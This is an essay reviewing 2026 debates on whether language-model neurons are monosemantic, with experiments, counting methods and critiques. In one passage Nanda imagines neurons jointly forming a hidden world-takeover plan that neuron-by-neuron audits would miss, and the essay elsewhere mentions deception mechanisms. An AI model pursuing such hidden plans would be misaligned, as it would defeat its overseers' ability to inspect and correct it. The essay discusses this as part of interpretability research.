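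He does not claim that this explains every confusing neuron. The essay, quoted at length in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026), lists five possible causes: poor tools, poor explanations, a network that learned badly, recursive generalization and superposition. In one large model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of seemingly random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the strings were encoded words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali led back to "pr" too. This case is convincing because a string has only one correct decoding, whereas it is easy to invent something that two photographs have in common.

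Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which meanings share a neuron. Under superposition, a network does best to combine features that rarely occur together. Recursive generalization combines features in a chain, where each resembles the next even if the first and last do not resemble each other. Unit 55 fits both predictions, because cats and cars share a shape and seldom appear in the same place.

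The order of events in training is more informative. Recursive generalization requires "iy" to come before "diy" and "diy" before "do it yourself", whereas superposition allows an unrelated second meaning to appear at any time. Researchers can check the order in models whose developers have published copies from different stages of training.

The two theories also differ on how much the rest of the network has to correct. A neuron in a transformer adds the same vector to the residual stream whichever of its meanings activated it. If the meanings are unrelated, part of that vector is wrong each time, and other neurons have to cancel that part. If the network treats the meanings as similar, other neurons have little to cancel.

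An experiment published soon after the essay partly supports each side. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. Its neurons were easy to read. They then trained a layer of only 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate one of these layers. About 20 of the new neurons carried most of the information about each original neuron, and each new neuron drew mostly on about 150 original ones. The two figures are roughly consistent, since there were eight times as many original neurons and 20 × 8 = 160.

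One of the new neurons combined four original neurons. The first activated at "own" and promoted names of body parts, the second promoted verbs after "they", the third promoted "again" or "in" after "together", and the fourth promoted expressions of time after "upon". Superposition predicts this kind of mixture. A reader could still describe all four as "stock phrases in children's stories", which shows how easily a broad description can cover different behaviors.

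However, original neurons that were often active together tended to share new neurons. The researchers measured how differently two original neurons were distributed over the new ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average was 0.29 for pairs that were often active together and 0.44 for pairs that tended not to be. This is closer to what Cammarata describes than to the toy models of 2022, in which features that occurred together tended to get separate directions.

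The experiment shows that compression can mix unrelated meanings in a network trained on real text. It does not show that ordinary training does this, because the researchers imposed the compression and trained the new layer only to imitate the old one. Their ordinary model of similar ability was still hard to read. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of its neurons correctly predicted whether they would be active 60.5% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the sparse model and 50% for guessing. Cammarata could reply that GPT-4o-mini is a weak tool and that this model was tiny, since he claims that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise.

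### From 1.7% to 70% to 90%

The figures that drew the most attention came from language models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata used current AI tools to examine 500 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of the model's neurons. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, he estimated that about 90% of the neuron "poles" do mainly one thing, though many also have smaller, related uses. About 7% do two related things, and he could not yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, but has left the details to a companion paper.

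The GPT-2 figure of 70% is based on 500 neurons, so its margin of error from chance is only about four percentage points. The more serious problem is what was counted to get each percentage.

The rise from 1.7% to 70% comes entirely from better tools and a different standard, because GPT-2 XL's neurons did not change between 2023 and 2026. The 2023 standard was how closely GPT-4's predictions matched a neuron's real activations. Only about 1,700 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, but 1.7% is about 5,200 neurons, so the 1.7% figure presumably reflects a somewhat lower cut-off.

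A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail such a test. Suppose a passage of ten tokens contains three colour names, with activations of 10, 2 and 2, and the word "bright", with an activation of 4. The other six tokens have activations of 0. The colour names account for 78% of the total activation, so "names of colours" is a fair description of what the neuron mainly responds to. But if GPT-4 predicts 10 for each colour name and 0 for everything else, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is only 0.62. Scoring the new explanations by the old method would show how much of the rise is due to better tools.

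The Qwen figure also counts something different. A pole is most naturally one side of a neuron's range, positive or negative. Neurons in GPT-2 often output slightly negative numbers, but never anything below about −0.17, so their negative side is very small. In Qwen3, each neuron multiplies two values:

activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

Here *g* and *u* are two different weighted sums of the neuron's inputs, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If *g* is 3, SiLU(*g*) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 when *u* is 2 and about −5.7 when *u* is −2. A negative activation makes the neuron add the opposite vector to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations can therefore occur on different text and have opposite effects, so the website *Neuron Persona Library* treats them separately. Its makers pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down and asked the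 model "Who are you?" each time, which gave 884,736 replies.

Counting poles makes a network look more readable than counting neurons does. Suppose 100 neurons have 200 poles, and 180 of the poles have a single function each. The other 20 poles belong to between 10 and 20 neurons, so only 80 to 90 neurons are readable at both poles. Even among those, a neuron that responds to legal text at one pole and recipes at the other counts as two successes, although in 2020 it would have been a good example of a polysemantic neuron.

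Mowshowitz warned that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the model, the tools, the standard and the unit of counting all changed.

### What counts as one meaning

People outside the field received the essay most warmly. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the day it was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, though he added in *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata "may well not be right". Interpretability researchers were mostly calmer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay's standard for a single meaning was too loose and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic.

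Cammarata replies in the essay that polysemanticity often describes the observer more than the neuron. If a neuron has two or three meanings, he argues, the network has probably grouped them because it treats them as similar. He advises researchers to describe a neuron without listing nouns, and gives the example of one that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative.

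That example shows why Nanda's objection matters. The more freely researchers can word their descriptions, the more sets of examples they can find a description for. In Google's 2021 study of BERT, people found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. A figure of 70% or 90% would mean much more if researchers also reported what the same procedure gives for random directions, or for a mix of examples from several neurons.

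Christopher Potts, a co-author of the 2023 study that tested OpenAI's best explanations, objected that many examples do not replace rigorous evaluation. Cammarata partly accepts this, calling the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen preliminary. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that the companion paper is to describe the language-model experiments in detail.

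Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, sets out what a rigorous reading of neurons could look like, without taking sides on whether neurons or learned features are the better unit. To find out which neurons respond to a "for" loop in Python code, he generates one set of prompts with real loops (A) and another in which the word "for" appears in a different role, such as in a comment (B). For each neuron he computes

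(average over A − average over B) / σ

where σ is how much the neuron's activation normally varies on ordinary code. If a neuron averages 3 on real loops and 1 on the other prompts, and σ is 0.5, it scores 4. Wilam then generates the prompts a second time to see how much the scores change by chance, and shuffles the labels A and B to check that the effect disappears. The same design would suit unit 55, with pointed and rounded versions of the same objects as A and B.

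*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) appears to contradict Cammarata. Nordfors studied Qwen3.8-27B and concluded that a neuron is "rarely a detector of one single thing". He identified sets of 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model's total, for abstract patterns such as the tipping point, and other sets for topics such as ecology. When he set the tipping-point neurons to zero, the model no longer recognised the pattern in a text about a collapsing ecosystem, but still named ecology as the subject. Switching off the same number of random neurons did not change its answers.

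The two results may be compatible. A neuron that detects sudden change would belong to the sets for tipping points, ecology and politics, and still have one meaning. Nordfors's evidence is also limited, because he does not explain how he assigned neurons to the sets, and the demonstrations cover only a few texts. In the ecosystem example, the altered model labeled the passage "Ecological Nonsense", so the alteration may have damaged more than its ability to recognize one pattern.

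### From readable neurons to a readable network

Nanda's other objection is that even if every description were correct, knowing part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee that nothing is missing. He imagines that the neuron for pointed objects, when active together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Checking neurons one at a time would never reveal this, and GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. Years earlier, a reader's comment on *Zoom In* had raised a similar worry that researchers might explain 95% of the weights but miss something hidden in the other 5%.

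The unexplained share is a small percentage, but it could still be a large number of poles. Qwen3.8-27B has about 1.1 million neurons, and therefore 2.2 million poles. If 2% to 4% of them had no explanation, that would be 44,000 to 88,000 poles, about the size of Nordfors's sets for a whole abstract pattern.

Cammarata thinks that understanding a network completely gets easier as the work proceeds. He compares a network to a crossword, in which every answer restricts the ones that cross it, and argues that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the part that matters most. A researcher who searches directly for "deception", for example, may miss the smaller mechanisms that contribute to it. The comparison is reasonable, but a crossword solver finds mistakes only by checking where the answers cross. In a network, this means checking that the weights between two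 neurons fit the descriptions of those neurons, as OpenAI's team did for curves.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, made the related objection that researchers still have to trace neurons into circuits. A correct description of every neuron would not explain how the model reaches an answer. Some evidence suggests that this tracing can work. Arora and colleagues found earlier in 2026 that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse-autoencoder features. Korznikov and colleagues also found small circuits in their sparse model, where a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a prediction. They have not shown that such circuits exist in models the size of Qwen3-32B.

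*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition and polysemantic neurons are separate matters, so even perfectly readable neurons would leave part of the problem unsolved. If every neuron in a layer had only one meaning, that would be evidence against superposition among those neurons, but it would not rule out superposition in the residual stream. The sparse model has 8,192 readable neurons in each layer, and all of them write to a stream with only 256 entries. At most 256 directions can be at right angles to one another in that stream, so the neurons' contributions must overlap.

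De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether the individual entries of this stream have any special meaning. They matched each property to the single entry that tracked it best, then rotated the whole space and repeated the matching. For example, if one of two independent, equally variable entries tracks sentiment perfectly, with a correlation of 1, a 45-degree rotation lowers the best correlation to 0.71, although the distances between all the activation vectors stay the same. If the original entries were arbitrary, a rotation would on average make no difference to the matches.

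Randomly rotating the entries made a small but consistent difference in 12 language models. When the researchers matched entries between pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original entries and 0.25 after rotation, and the original entries did better in every pair. On average, they also matched grammatical properties, word meanings and recordings of human brain activity better than the rotated ones did. This advantage was close to zero before training and grew during training. But when the researchers searched for the best possible rotation, it did much better than the original entries in every model, so most of the information they tested for does not lie along single entries.

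De Varda and colleagues regard their results as complementary to Cammarata's essay. They point out that they studied the residual stream, not MLP neurons, and that an entry in the stream can be more informative than a random direction without having a single meaning. Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, does not expect neurons to be enough. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but predicts that researchers will need a different method for the residual stream and another for attention.
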